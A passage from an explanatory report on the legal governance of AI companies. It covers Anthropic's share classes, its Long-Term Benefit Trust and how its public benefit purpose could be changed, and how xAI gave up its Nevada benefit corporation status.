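Policies and pledges can also support a claim under the charter. A stockholder of Anthropic could point to a detailed safety policy and ask for the minutes of the board's discussion of it, to find out whether the directors knew they were departing from it. A company without such policies would give a plaintiff much less to ask about, so labs have an incentive not to publish clear commitments.

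### Is a broad clause better?

The main argument for a broad purpose is that it can last while the technology changes. Anthropic wrote its first certificate in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. A purpose tied to the methods or dangers people had in mind then might be out of date by now. The Responsible Scaling Policy was much more specific, and Anthropic overhauled it within three years. If the policy's pledge to pause had been in the charter, the company would have needed a stockholder vote to remove it.

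A broad clause also gives directors more protection when they do the right thing in a situation nobody foresaw. If the charter had committed Anthropic only to preventing catastrophic accidents, the directors could still have refused to allow mass surveillance, but they could not easily have said that the refusal served the stated benefit. They would have had to rely on the interests of the people the company affects, or on business reasons. The purpose is also meant to outlast the people who wrote it, so it has to cover questions they could not predict. The Standard reported that directors would still have to follow the provisions on the public benefit purpose if the Long-Term Benefit Trust's special stock ever passed to someone who does not share the mission.

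The argument against enforceability is that such a broad promise is very hard to break. The Los Angeles Times column compares the Company Purpose with Google's "Don't be evil", which it calls righteous-sounding but vague and "largely wishful". Unlike that motto, Anthropic's purpose has legal force, but this matters only if someone can show a breach. In both of the 2026 decisions, a stockholder would have to challenge how the board decided, because the clause allows either outcome.

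The argument that broad wording lasts longer is strongest for the purpose clause and weaker for the rest of the charter. Anthropic could keep its broad clause and add a few precise rules about how directors make decisions, such as requiring the board to read an independent safety report before each major release. Such a rule would not go out of date when the technology changed, and the board's minutes would show whether it had been followed.

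OpenAI has moved some way in this direction. Its certificate has an equally broad purpose, to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". According to CNA, though, it also requires the board to consider only that mission, not stockholders' interests, on questions of safety and security. Under a rule like that, the directors of Birch, the imaginary lab that released its model early, could not have counted the $2 billion in profit as a reason to release it. If the minutes showed that they had, a stockholder could prove a breach without showing that the release was bad for humanity.

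Under such a rule, directors could still consider the money and leave it out of the minutes. It is also unclear how the rule fits with the balancing requirement, or whether the safe harbor would cover a board that broke it, and no court has ruled on either question. But a stockholder would be arguing about something the board did on a particular day, which is easier to prove than a claim about the long-term benefit of humanity.

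## Who inside Anthropic can defend its purpose, and who can remove it?

A stockholder's lawsuit would rarely change what Anthropic does, so the company's purpose depends mostly on the people who choose its directors and vote on its charter. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. The seven founders together cast just over half of the vote on most other matters, so outside investors cannot outvote them despite owning far more of the company.

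### Five classes of share

A share usually gives its owner both a claim on the company's profits and a vote. Anthropic has split these rights among five classes of common stock. The cover of the registration statement it filed in October 2026 describes the classes.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and other stockholders | General matters, with one vote per share | Yes |
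| N | Mainly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has one share | Electing and removing the Class T directors | No |
| F | Founder LLC, a company whose members are the seven founders, which has one share | General matters, with 50.1% of the total vote, including the election of the other directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

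The number of votes held by the Class F share adjusts so that it always carries 50.1% of the total, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, a report on the final prospectus. That gives it about 1.004 votes for every Class A vote (0.501/0.499). If Anthropic issues another billion Class A shares, the founders gain about a billion votes without paying anything.

Each founder has one vote in Founder LLC. A majority normally decides how to vote the Class F share, though some decisions need more than a majority, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, cannot vote the share alone. If the founders cannot agree, the share's votes generally split the same way as the Class A holders' votes, subject to a quorum.

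The founders also own Class A shares. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists holdings of about 241 million to 245 million shares each, including some stock options. These add up to about 1.7 billion. Anthropic's first trade, at $111.50, valued the company at about $2 trillion, which implies roughly 18 billion shares, so the founders would own about 9% of the company. If all 18 billion shares were Class A, the founders would have 50.1% of the general vote through Class F and nearly 5% through their Class A shares, or about 55%. If a third of the shares were nonvoting Class N, the founders would have about 57%.

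The roughly 980 million shares sold in the offering carry only 3% to 4% of the general vote on the same assumptions.

Anthropic's largest business partners have even less formal power. Zvi lists Google, Amazon and the company's Public Benefit Fund among the holders of Class N shares, and Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. A Class N share generally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer. These sales will add public votes over time, but the Class F share's votes will grow to match.

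Dario Amodei has some votes that the other founders lack. The exhibits to Anthropic's filing include two irrevocable proxies that let him vote the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). A proxy of this kind lets someone give shares away and keep the votes attached to them, which could matter as the founders carry out their pledge to donate 80% of their wealth.

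Zvi reports that employees get Class E shares almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity, so those who have pledged the most have the most votes. An employee who joins a competitor loses the Class E shares. Before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employee stock as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues.

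### Who chooses the seven directors

According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), before the listing common stockholders elected two of the seven directors, Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president. Holders of preferred stock, which Anthropic had sold to earlier investors, elected Yasmin Razavi. The Trust elected the other four, but only three were in office: Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis.

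Jay Kreps, the fourth Trust director, resigned in May 2026, and his seat was still empty in early October. For at least four months, the Trust's directors were three of the six on the board. The charter let the chief executive break a tied board vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. The Trust had the right to a majority but did not use it while the company was preparing to go public.

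After the listing, the Trust still fills a majority of the board's authorized seats on paper, but it reportedly chooses only three directors by itself. The other stockholders elect three more, whom Founder LLC chooses in practice. The Trust nominates the seventh, who also needs the consent of a board committee that the founders will probably control. Zvi likewise calls one of the Trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

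If the report is right, neither the Trust nor the founders can fill a majority of the board alone. Each has three directors, and the seventh must be acceptable to both. If they could not agree on anyone, the seat would stay empty and the board could split three to three. That would favor the founders if the new charter kept the chief executive's tie-breaking vote.

Nasdaq rules treat Anthropic as a "controlled company" because of the Trust's power over the board, according to The Standard. Controlled companies do not need an independent nominating committee, and Anthropic has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee, giving a founder more influence over who joins the board. Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust, make up the board's safety and risk committee.

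### What the Long-Term Benefit Trust can do

Anthropic created the Trust in 2023 and gave it power in stages, tied to dates and to the amount of money the company had raised. One stage in the earlier charter, which AI Lab Watch quoted, depended on the board finding that Anthropic had raised $6 billion. Anthropic had raised far more than that by the time it listed, so the Trust's right to elect most of the board had already taken full effect.

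In July 2026 Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, joined Neil Buddy Shah, Richard Fontaine and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar as a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (Asianet Newsable, *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust*). Shah, who works in global health, chairs the Trust. Fontaine is a national security expert, and Cuéllar's background is in law and international affairs. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined on October 21 (CNA, *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*), bringing the Trust to its intended five members. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

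The trustees have three main ways to influence the company:

- They elect and remove the Class T directors, subject to the reported limit on one seat.
- They advise the board and executives on AI's risks and effects on society.
- Under the charter in force before the listing, they received advance notice of certain actions, including the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares.

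The trustees cannot run the company. TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson said in 2023 that the Trust could not remove the chief executive, the president or any other employee. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reads the 2026 prospectus the same way. If the trustees wanted a new chief executive, they would have to persuade the directors they elected to vote for one, replace any who refused, and find a fourth vote. On the reported division of seats, that vote would have to come from the jointly chosen director or one the founders elected.

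The directors the Trust elects do not work for it. Like all directors, they must balance the three interests in section 365(a), and they are free to disagree with the trustees. The trustees can respond by removing a director, which is a strong threat but a slow way to influence one decision, such as whether to release a model next week.

The trustees have duties of their own. In most trusts, the beneficiaries can sue trustees who misbehave. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which exists to carry out an aim, and that aim matches the company's. It has no beneficiaries in the usual sense, so the trust agreement has to say who can enforce it. According to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by Anthropic's outside lawyers, the company can enforce the agreement, and so can groups of stockholders who have held a large enough stake for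 long enough.

Like section 367, that list leaves out customers and the public. The company and its long-term investors can sue the trustees, who are supposed to check them. An investor might sue trustees who put safety above everything else, claiming that they had failed to balance it against financial interests. If the trustees did nothing while the company abandoned its purpose, only the company itself and investors who had probably gained from the change could sue them.

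The Trust's funding also affects its independence. Class T shares pay no dividends so that the trustees cannot profit from the company's success. The Trust therefore has no income from its shares to pay for its own lawyers or technical experts, and it depends on whatever funding the trust agreement or an outside source provides. Trustees who relied on Anthropic's executives for staff and information would find it harder to challenge them.

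### Could the Trust sue?

The Trust probably cannot sue if Anthropic neglects its purpose. No court has considered the question, so this is an inference from the text of section 367. The Trust has one share out of roughly 18 billion, far short of the 2% ownership threshold. The share has no right to dividends and does not trade on any market, so it seems to fail the $2 million test too.

The statute refers to market value, and Class T has no market. The trustees' lawyers could still argue that a share that elects most of the board of a $1.5 trillion company must be worth more than $2 million. The Trust could also join a group of investors who met the threshold, but its own share would add almost nothing to their total.

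Company insiders can meet the ownership threshold more easily. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, reported selling 830,000 Class A shares on November 27 at about $90 to $92 each in *SEC Form 4*, a required report of an insider's trades (Rao, 2026). He still reported owning about 2 million shares, far more than the threshold, though some were restricted stock units. He could probably sue over the purpose, but the body that Anthropic created to protect it probably could not.

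As a stockholder, the Trust can also ask for board minutes under section 220. Section 225 lets any stockholder ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether a director's election or removal was valid, so the trustees could go to court if the company refused to seat someone they had elected. Such a suit would enforce the Trust's voting rights rather than the balancing requirement, so the threshold should not apply. The Trust could also buy $2 million of Class A stock, but then it would have the kind of financial interest that Anthropic designed it to avoid.

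### How a Delaware company changes its purpose

Until 2020, Delaware required a PBC to get two-thirds of the stockholder vote to change or delete its public benefit, give up the PBC form, or merge into a company without a similar purpose. The legislature then removed this rule, so a PBC can now change its purpose or give up the form in the same way that any Delaware company changes its charter.

Section 242 sets out two steps for amending the charter. First, the board passes a resolution that proposes the amendment and declares it advisable. Stockholders cannot start the process themselves, however many votes they have. Second, holders of a majority of all outstanding voting stock, not just of the votes cast, must approve the amendment, so not voting has the same effect as voting no.

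An amendment that would harm the special rights of one class of stock needs a third approval, from a majority of that class. The Delaware Supreme Court read this rule narrowly in 2024, in a case about Fox and Snap. Holders of nonvoting shares argued that they should have had a separate vote on charter amendments that made it harder to sue officers. The court disagreed because the right to sue belonged to all stockholders, not just their class. By the same reasoning, Google and Amazon would probably not get a class vote if Anthropic changed its purpose, even though their Class N shares can vote where the law requires it.

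A merger can also change a charter, and it too needs a board resolution and a majority of the outstanding vote. Under Delaware case law, though, the separate class vote does not apply to a merger, even one that eliminates the class, unless the charter extends that vote to mergers.

Anthropic's charter could also require more than the statute does to change the purpose, such as a two-thirds vote or the trustees' consent. Without such a clause, the statute's ordinary rules apply.

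### The votes at Anthropic

Under the ordinary rules, the founders can supply the entire stockholder vote needed to change Anthropic's purpose. Their Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote, so the other stockholders together could not stop them. Four of the seven founders could normally direct the share, unless Founder LLC's rules require more for this kind of decision.

The founders still need the board to propose the change, which takes four votes if all seven directors attend. The three directors whom the founders elect and the jointly chosen director could supply those votes, without any director whom the Trust chose by itself. Dario and Daniela Amodei are both directors and founders, so in theory six people could change the purpose: the two of them, two other directors and two other founders.

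The seventh director is therefore the most important obstacle to such a change. The trustees could refuse to nominate anyone they expected to support it, and could try to remove the director before the vote if they learned about it in time. An empty seat might not save the purpose, because three of six directors could pass the resolution if the chief executive could still break a tie.

Assuming all 18 billion shares vote, the founders have about 55% of the votes, counting their own Class A shares. That is enough today without anyone else's support. Under the old two-thirds rule, they would have needed nearly 12 more points, or about a quarter of everyone else's votes.

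Ending PBC status takes the same two steps, because it requires deleting the public benefit provisions from the charter. The founders have little reason to do this, since the PBC form shields the board from stockholders and the broad purpose rarely limits what the board can do.

Abolishing the Trust by charter amendment is harder. Deleting its right to elect directors would harm the special rights of Class T, so a majority of that class would have to agree. The Trust has a veto because it owns the only Class T share. The statute does not let a charter remove this veto, but a charter can give Class T special terms from the start, such as a clause that ends the share's powers if certain other stockholders vote to remove them. Using that clause would not amend the charter, so the Trust could not veto it.

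Anthropic's founders and employees together appear able to overrule the Trust, according to Zvi's reading of the filing. The Class E shares matter because neither group can do it alone. Employees who have pledged a lot of stock to charity have the most votes, and they have less to gain from a higher share price than employees who have pledged nothing. They might be reluctant to help the founders remove a safety check, or they might side with executives they know against trustees they have never met.

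Libnanews reports that the Class F share, which gives the founders their extra votes, begins to expire when there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 days in a row. To be eligible, a founder reportedly has to keep a minimum number of shares. After a further 450-day transition, or about 18 months in all, the company takes the share back without payment. Dissolving Founder LLC can also end the arrangement. Class E expires along with Class F, so the founders and employees would also lose their power to overrule the Trust.

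| | While the Class F share exists | After it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Change the purpose or end PBC status | Four directors at a full meeting, and Founder LLC | Four directors at a full meeting, and a majority of Class A: about 9 billion shares if all 18 billion vote, or 6 billion if a third are still Class N |
| Delete the Trust's powers by charter amendment | The same, and the Trust | The same, and the Trust |
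| Overrule the Trust without its consent | The founders and the employees together | That route closes, and anything else depends on the terms of Class T |

The Trust becomes much stronger after the Class F share ends. It keeps its right to elect directors, and no other group has a fixed majority of the remaining votes. Zvi expects the Trust to run Anthropic from then on. The founders would have only their Class A shares, about 9% of the company today and about 2% after they gave away 80% of their stock.

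Without Class F, public investors would gain the power to approve or block a change of purpose, but they would struggle to use it. If 80% of Class A shares voted and 60% of those votes favored a change, it would fail because only 48% of the outstanding shares had approved it. The same vote could succeed while Class F exists, if the founders were deadlocked and their 50.1% of the voting power followed the Class A split. Adding 60% of the founders' share would bring the total in favor to 54%.

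Investors would also find it hard to take over the board. After the Class F share ends, Anthropic will divide its directors into three groups with three-year terms, so stockholders will elect only about a third each year. An investor who wanted to drop the purpose would need several years to replace all of Class A's directors, and would still face the Trust's majority.

### Is the Trust too weak or too strong?

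Zach Stein-Perlman, the writer who obtained Anthropic's earlier certificates, argued in a 2024 forum post that the Trust might be powerless because investors could override it. When Anthropic announced the Trust, it said that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It had not published the trust agreement, so outsiders could not tell how large those majorities had to be. If Google, Amazon and a few funds could form them, the Trust would have power only as long as it did nothing that investors seriously disliked.

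One reply was that large investors might not use their power to override the trustees. Publicly abolishing the body that Anthropic presents as its safeguard would harm them, including through bad publicity and perhaps the loss of employees who joined because of it. But the trustees would also know about the override, and might avoid a fight they expected to lose. Outsiders would not be able to tell this from ordinary agreement between the trustees and the company.

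The charter gave some support to the Trust's defenders. The September 2026 version, which loops examined, had no provision that let other stockholders override the Trust. Converting the Class T share into ordinary stock required the Trust's own consent and large majorities of several other classes. Any override therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was still secret, and loops asked Anthropic to publish both that agreement and a voting agreement that might also bind the Trust.

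Anthropic's October filing settled part of this dispute by including the trust agreement and the founders' agreement as exhibits, so investors can now read the terms. Stein-Perlman was right that the Trust can be overridden. But on Zvi's reading, the founders and employees can use the override, while the big technology companies own shares that normally cannot vote. Stein-Perlman worried that outside investors would overrule the Trust in pursuit of profit, which now looks less likely than a disagreement between the Trust and the founders.

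Jesse Fried, a law professor at Harvard, and Idan Reiter worry instead that the guardians of a company's mission can endanger the company. In a 2026 paper, they call this "Ben & Jerry's risk", after the ice cream maker that Unilever, a consumer goods group, bought in 2000. The deal left an independent board in charge of the brand's social mission, and its members chose their own successors. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied Palestinian territories, and several US states cut their investments in Unilever. Unilever then sold the Israeli business to its local licensee, and the independent board sued Unilever over the sale.

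Anthropic's Trust has some of the same features. Its members choose their own successors. They also have no financial stake, so they would not lose money if they damaged the company. Much more money is at risk, too. Unilever lost some investors and got a lot of bad publicity over an ice cream dispute, while a Trust that forced Anthropic to withdraw its best model could cost stockholders hundreds of billions of dollars.

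OpenAI is the clearest warning from the AI industry. In November 2023 its nonprofit board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Almost all of the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within days. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the Trust, told TheWrap that stability was a key aim, but she thought something similar could still happen at Anthropic.

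Anthropic's structure addresses much of this concern. Its trustees can act only through directors, who must also consider stockholders' financial interests, whereas Ben & Jerry's independent board had direct authority over the brand's mission. The company can sue trustees who exceed their powers. The founders elect three directors and reportedly have a say over a fourth, and together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign to reverse their board's decision, but Anthropic's employees can vote in some disputes of this kind.

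Each of these limits on the Trust also weakens its ability to defend the purpose, because founders and employees who can stop trustees from going too far can also stop them when they are right. How much this matters depends on whether the founders or the trustees are more likely to betray the purpose. Anthropic sides with the founders in its filing, calling them "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. That may be true of the present founders, who left OpenAI together in 2020 and have stayed together since. But a purpose clause is most useful when the people in charge change their minds about the purpose, and in that case the founders would be voting against it.

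The trustees' interests and expertise matter too. Zvi thinks the Trust still looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher, was a trustee in 2023. The five current trustees come from economics, physics, global health, national security and law, and none has made a career in technical AI safety. They may be better than a panel of researchers at judging whether executives are honest or whether a government contract is wise. But they would be less able to tell whether a safety report had missed a danger, and would have to rely on Anthropic's staff or outside experts for that.

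## What did xAI promise under Nevada law, and how did the promise end?

xAI's public purpose lasted 14 months at most, and possibly less than six. Elon Musk's AI company was a benefit corporation, Nevada's counterpart to the Delaware PBC. On paper, Nevada required more of it than Delaware requires of Anthropic: a benefit to society and the environment as a whole, a public report every year, and a two-thirds stockholder vote before the company could give up the form. xAI gave it up anyway, and more than a year passed before the public found out.

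### A purpose that fits any business

Every Nevada benefit corporation must pursue a "general public benefit". The Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, which governs these companies, defines this as "a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole". The impact must come from the company's business and operations, so charitable donations alone probably would not be enough. xAI adopted the same wording as its purpose.

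A company can add specific benefits, such as improving human health or promoting the advancement of knowledge, but it must still pursue a general public benefit. According to Teslarati's *Elon Musk’s xAI highlights societal impact with Nevada incorporation*, xAI's website described its work as accelerating "human scientific discovery". That would have been a natural specific benefit to add, but none of the press reports on xAI's filing mentions one.

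The general purpose did not mention AI, and a company in any industry could have had the same one. A stockholder who sued over it would have had to show that xAI's activities, taken together, failed to make society and the environment materially better off. Gains in science could have made up for pollution near a data center.

In one respect, though, xAI's promise was easier to test than Anthropic's promise to benefit humanity, because Nevada required xAI to measure its impact against a third-party standard, while Delaware lets a board write its own. The organization that sets the standard cannot have a material financial relationship with the company, and representatives of the industry can fill at most a third of the seats on its governing body. The organization must also publish its criteria, the weight it gives each one, and its sources of funding.

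The standard has to cover workers, customers, communities and the environment, but it does not have to cover the dangers of a particular technology. xAI could therefore have earned a good score without answering questions about how it tested its models.

### What Nevada directors must do

Directors of a Nevada benefit corporation must "consider" how their decisions affect, among other things, stockholders, workers, customers, the community, the local and global environment, the company's short-term and long-term interests, and its ability to achieve its public benefit. Neither Nevada's nor Delaware's law specifies how much weight directors must give each interest, although Delaware's requirement that directors "balance" three interests sounds more demanding.

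A Nevada company can change this by stating that it intends to give priority to a specific public benefit, which removes some of its directors' freedom to put other interests first. An AI company could use this option to put safety before profit, but it is available only for a specific benefit, and there are no reports that xAI used it.

The chapter also treats creating a public benefit as being in the company's best interests, so a director can defend spending on the purpose against a stockholder who complains that the money should have gone to profit. Early press coverage of xAI's status concentrated on this protection. According to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure*, the structure would let xAI focus less on its obligations to shareholders. That roughly describes what directors may do, but the law does not require them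 to do it.

Nevada protects directors from damages more thoroughly than Delaware does. Chapter 78B rules out damages against directors for the company's failure to pursue or create a public benefit. Section 78.138 of Nevada's general corporation law further protects directors of every kind of corporation by presuming that they acted in good faith, on an informed basis and in the company's interests. To recover damages, a plaintiff must overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law.

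Unlike Delaware's exculpation, Nevada's protection applies automatically unless the charter provides for greater liability, and it can cover some disloyal decisions. At Birch, the imaginary AI lab, the director with the $30 million bonus could owe damages under Delaware law if the company suffered a loss. Under Nevada law, the plaintiff would also have to prove something like intentional misconduct.

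### Who can bring an enforcement proceeding

Chapter 78B channels all claims about the purpose into one type of lawsuit, a "benefit enforcement proceeding". It covers a company's failure to pursue its public benefit, a director's or officer's breach of the chapter's duties, and a failure to deliver or publish the annual report. The company can bring the proceeding itself. Otherwise, only these people can bring it on the company's behalf:

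- a stockholder who owned at least 2% of a class or series of shares when the misconduct happened;
- any director;
- a person or group that owns at least 5% of the company's parent; and
- anyone else whom the company's charter or bylaws authorize.

Nevada lets more people sue than Delaware does. A dissenting director can sue without owning any stock, which Delaware does not allow. The 2% test applies to a single class or series, so an investor with a much smaller share of the whole company can meet it. For example, if a company has 900 million common shares and a series of 100 million preferred shares, someone with 2 million preferred shares can sue while owning only 0.2% of the company. The last item on the list is the most promising for making a purpose enforceable, because a company could use it to let its employees or a charity sue.

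In other ways Nevada restricts stockholder suits more than Delaware does. It has no equivalent of Delaware's $2 million test for listed companies. Its 2% provision refers to "a shareholder", while the one on parent companies refers to a "person or group of persons", so a company could argue that stockholders may not pool their shares to reach 2%. However, Nevada's statutes ordinarily treat the singular as including the plural, which supports pooling. Because a missing report also falls under the enforcement proceeding, the owner of one share cannot sue over it in Nevada, but probably could in Delaware.

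A successful plaintiff gets no damages from the company for its failure to create a public benefit. If the court finds that the company broke the rules "without justification", it can award the plaintiff reasonable expenses, including lawyers' fees.

| | Nevada benefit corporation | Delaware PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | General benefit to society and the environment, plus any specific benefits | One or more specific benefits, along with responsible and sustainable operation |
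| Directors' duty | Consider a list of interests | Balance three interests |
| Report | Every year, to stockholders and on the company's website, using an outside standard | At least every two years, to stockholders only, using any standard |
| Who can sue | Directors, holders of 2% of a class or series, holders of 5% of a parent, and anyone the charter or bylaws authorize | Holders of 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, $2 million of stock if that is less |
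| Damages from directors | None for failing to create the benefit, and otherwise only for serious misconduct | Usually none, unless directors had a conflict of interest or the charter opts out of section 365(c) |
| Vote to give up the form | Two-thirds of every class and series, including nonvoting shares | A majority of the outstanding voting stock |

Most of Nevada's law comes from the model statute, including the definition of general public benefit, the special lawsuit and the two-thirds vote. Nevada left out the model's requirement that companies file their report with a state office. It also left out the "benefit director", an independent board member who gives an opinion each year on whether the company pursued its purpose. In Nevada the whole board gives that opinion about itself. If the board thinks the company materially failed to pursue its purpose, the report must explain how.

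### What the records show

Most of the public evidence about xAI's status comes from Nevada's corporate records and from press reports about them.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 9, 2023 | X.AI Corp. files its charter in Nevada |
| Late November 2023 | xAI makes another filing, which leads to press reports that it is a benefit corporation |
| By May 9, 2024 | State records show that the status has ended |
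| June 2024 | xAI begins using gas turbines to power its data center in Memphis, Tennessee |
| March 28, 2025 | xAI acquires X, formerly Twitter |
| May 2025 | Musk's lawyer still calls xAI a public benefit corporation |
| August 25, 2025 | CNBC reports that the status ended in 2024 |
| February 2, 2026 | SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquires xAI |
| June 12, 2026 | SpaceX's shares begin trading |

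The end of xAI's benefit corporation status is better documented than the start. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a printout from Nevada's business portal, lists X.AI Corp. as an ordinary domestic corporation with a for-profit charter. It could already have been a benefit corporation, because Nevada companies add that status to an ordinary corporate form by including a statement in the charter. According to MediaPost's summary of CNBC's reporting, Musk incorporated xAI with the status in 2023. But the first press reports, beginning with Peterson's *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal*, appeared around the end of that year, and two outlets that repeated her story mentioned the November filing. If that filing created the status, xAI held it for less than six months.

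Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, found the records behind CNBC's report. The group is not neutral, since it later filed a brief against xAI, with 28 scholars and civil society groups, in a case about California's law on disclosing AI training data, according to Surveillance Technology Oversight Project's *xAI LLC v. Bonta* (2026). But the evidence for xAI's exit from benefit corporation status is a state filing, and its date does not depend on LASST's opinion of the company.

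In May 2025, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff described xAI as a public benefit corporation that Musk had founded to help accelerate scientific research, but xAI had not been one for about a year. According to CNBC, Toberoff seemed unaware of the change. Fortune also described xAI as a public benefit corporation that month. xAI did not respond to questions about the change.

### Did xAI fail to publish a report?

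CNBC also reported that xAI had not delivered annual reports on its social and environmental impact while it was a benefit corporation. This is the most specific allegation against the company, but it is weaker than it sounds.

Nevada uses the model law's deadline for benefit reports, which is 120 days after the end of the financial year. If xAI used the calendar year, its report for 2023 was due on April 29, 2024, and its benefit status had ended by May 9, so xAI missed at most one report. It may have missed none if its financial year ended in March, or if it planned to send the report with a later annual report to stockholders, which the law also allows.

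Chapter 78B does not require a benefit corporation to file its report with the state, so the absence of a report from Nevada's records does not prove a breach. The absence of a report from xAI's website would be better evidence, and stockholders would know whether they had received one.

Giving up benefit corporation status probably mattered more for the next report. If xAI had kept the status, its board would have had to publish an assessment of the company's 2024 performance, including its environmental performance, against an outside standard by the end of April 2025. In 2024, xAI installed dozens of gas turbines in Memphis without the pollution controls that it and its supplier had promised, according to MediaPost. The NAACP, the civil rights organization, sued under the Clean Air Act. The assessment would have been due while this dispute was going on.

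MediaPost links the end of xAI's benefit corporation status to a change in the company's approach to the environment. The timing fits, since the turbines came about a month later. But a benefit corporation could have installed the same turbines after its directors considered the people of Memphis and decided the data center was worth it. Keeping the status would have made that decision harder to defend publicly, but would not have prevented it.

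### Why xAI might have left

Nobody outside the company has shown who voted to end the status or why. Some critics alleged that it had served mainly as publicity. TipRanks' *Elon Musk's xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status* recounts that Musk fell out with OpenAI, the AI lab he co-founded as a nonprofit, before he started xAI. xAI's legal commitment to society made a useful contrast with OpenAI, which Musk was suing for abandoning its mission when xAI dropped the status. His lawyer still used the label a year later, which suggests that it had some value in that dispute. This does not show that Musk chose the status for that reason, and a company that cared only about appearances had little to gain by dropping it.

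xAI may also have had ordinary business reasons for the change. The Decoder reported in 2023 that xAI planned to raise at least $1 billion, and xAI announced a $6 billion round later in May 2024. New investors may have asked for a conventional company, or xAI's lawyers may have wanted one before negotiations finished. xAI also had a reason to act early, because under Nevada's voting rule each new series of shares it sold would have had its own vote on any later exit. The lawyers may also have seen an annual report and an extra type of lawsuit as burdens with no benefit to a company that Musk already controlled.

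None of these explanations requires bad faith, and neither does the lack of an announcement, since private companies often amend their charters without telling the press. Nevada requires the certificate for each share to carry the words "This entity is a benefit corporation", but chapter 78B does not require a company to tell anyone when it stops being one. Still, xAI had received favorable coverage for its status and could easily have corrected the record, but it did not, even after the press and its owner's lawyer had repeated the mistake.

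### Could anyone have stopped it?

Holders of just over a third of any class or series of shares could have kept xAI a benefit corporation. Nevada requires two-thirds of all the votes in each class or series to end that status, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. Shares that normally have no vote get one on this change. If xAI had sold a series of 100 million preferred shares, investors with 33.4 million of them could have blocked the change, even if Musk owned all the other shares.

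This is much stronger protection than Delaware offers. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds the only share of one class of Anthropic's stock, so Nevada's rule would have given the trustees a veto over any attempt to drop the purpose. But the rule protects a purpose only if somebody with enough shares wants to keep it. Musk could have approved the change at xAI alone if he owned two-thirds of every class. Otherwise, some of the other investors must have agreed with him. The ownership figures for May 2024 are not public.

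A stockholder who objected had few other options. When a Nevada company becomes a benefit corporation, stockholders who disagree can require it to buy their shares at market value, but Chapter 78B gives no such right to those who disagree with giving up that status. Nevada also lets stockholders approve changes in writing, without a meeting, so a small investor might not have had a chance to argue against the change.

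xAI was still a benefit corporation when its directors proposed the amendment, so they had to consider how it would affect everyone on the statutory list and the company's ability to achieve its public benefit. If they had ignored this duty, a dissenting director could, in theory, have sued. But directors who spent an hour considering these effects would have met the requirement and could then have gone ahead.

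A faulty vote would be a better ground for a lawsuit. Under the chapter, the amendment takes effect only if it gets the two-thirds vote, so if one class of xAI's stock had fallen short, the company would have remained a benefit corporation whatever its filing stated. There is no evidence that this happened, and any evidence would be hard to find because stockholders have much narrower rights to inspect company records in Nevada than in Delaware. Generally, only those with at least 15% of the shares can see the books of account.

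### Could anyone sue over the earlier period?

A shareholder with 2% of a class of xAI's stock in early 2024 might have sued later that year over the missing report, or over a failure to pursue the public benefit. xAI would probably have argued that Chapter 78B no longer applied to it, since the chapter's definition of a benefit corporation excludes companies that have ended the status. The chapter does not address whether such a suit can proceed after a company ends the status, but a court might well have rejected xAI's argument, because otherwise any company could escape a lawsuit by amending its charter.

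The plaintiff would have gained little. They could not have recovered damages for the company's failure to create a public benefit, and would have had trouble showing that a missing report caused xAI any loss. At best, they would have won an order to publish a report about 2023, when xAI had barely begun to offer its chatbot, and perhaps legal fees.

The mergers have since closed off most of these claims. The Nevada Supreme Court held in *Cohen v. Mirage Resorts* (2003) that stockholders who lose their shares in a merger generally lose their derivative claims, as in Delaware. Investors in SpaceX cannot use the rule for owners of a parent company, because xAI was not a subsidiary of SpaceX when it was a benefit corporation. The remaining potential plaintiffs are xAI itself, which SpaceX controls, and possibly a director, who would have no obvious reason to sue.

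### From xAI to SpaceX

xAI acquired X's parent company in March 2025, and CNBC reported that it did not take up the benefit corporation status again. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes both this deal and SpaceX's later purchase of X.AI Holdings Corp., xAI's holding company, as transactions between companies under common control. In other words, Musk controlled both sides.

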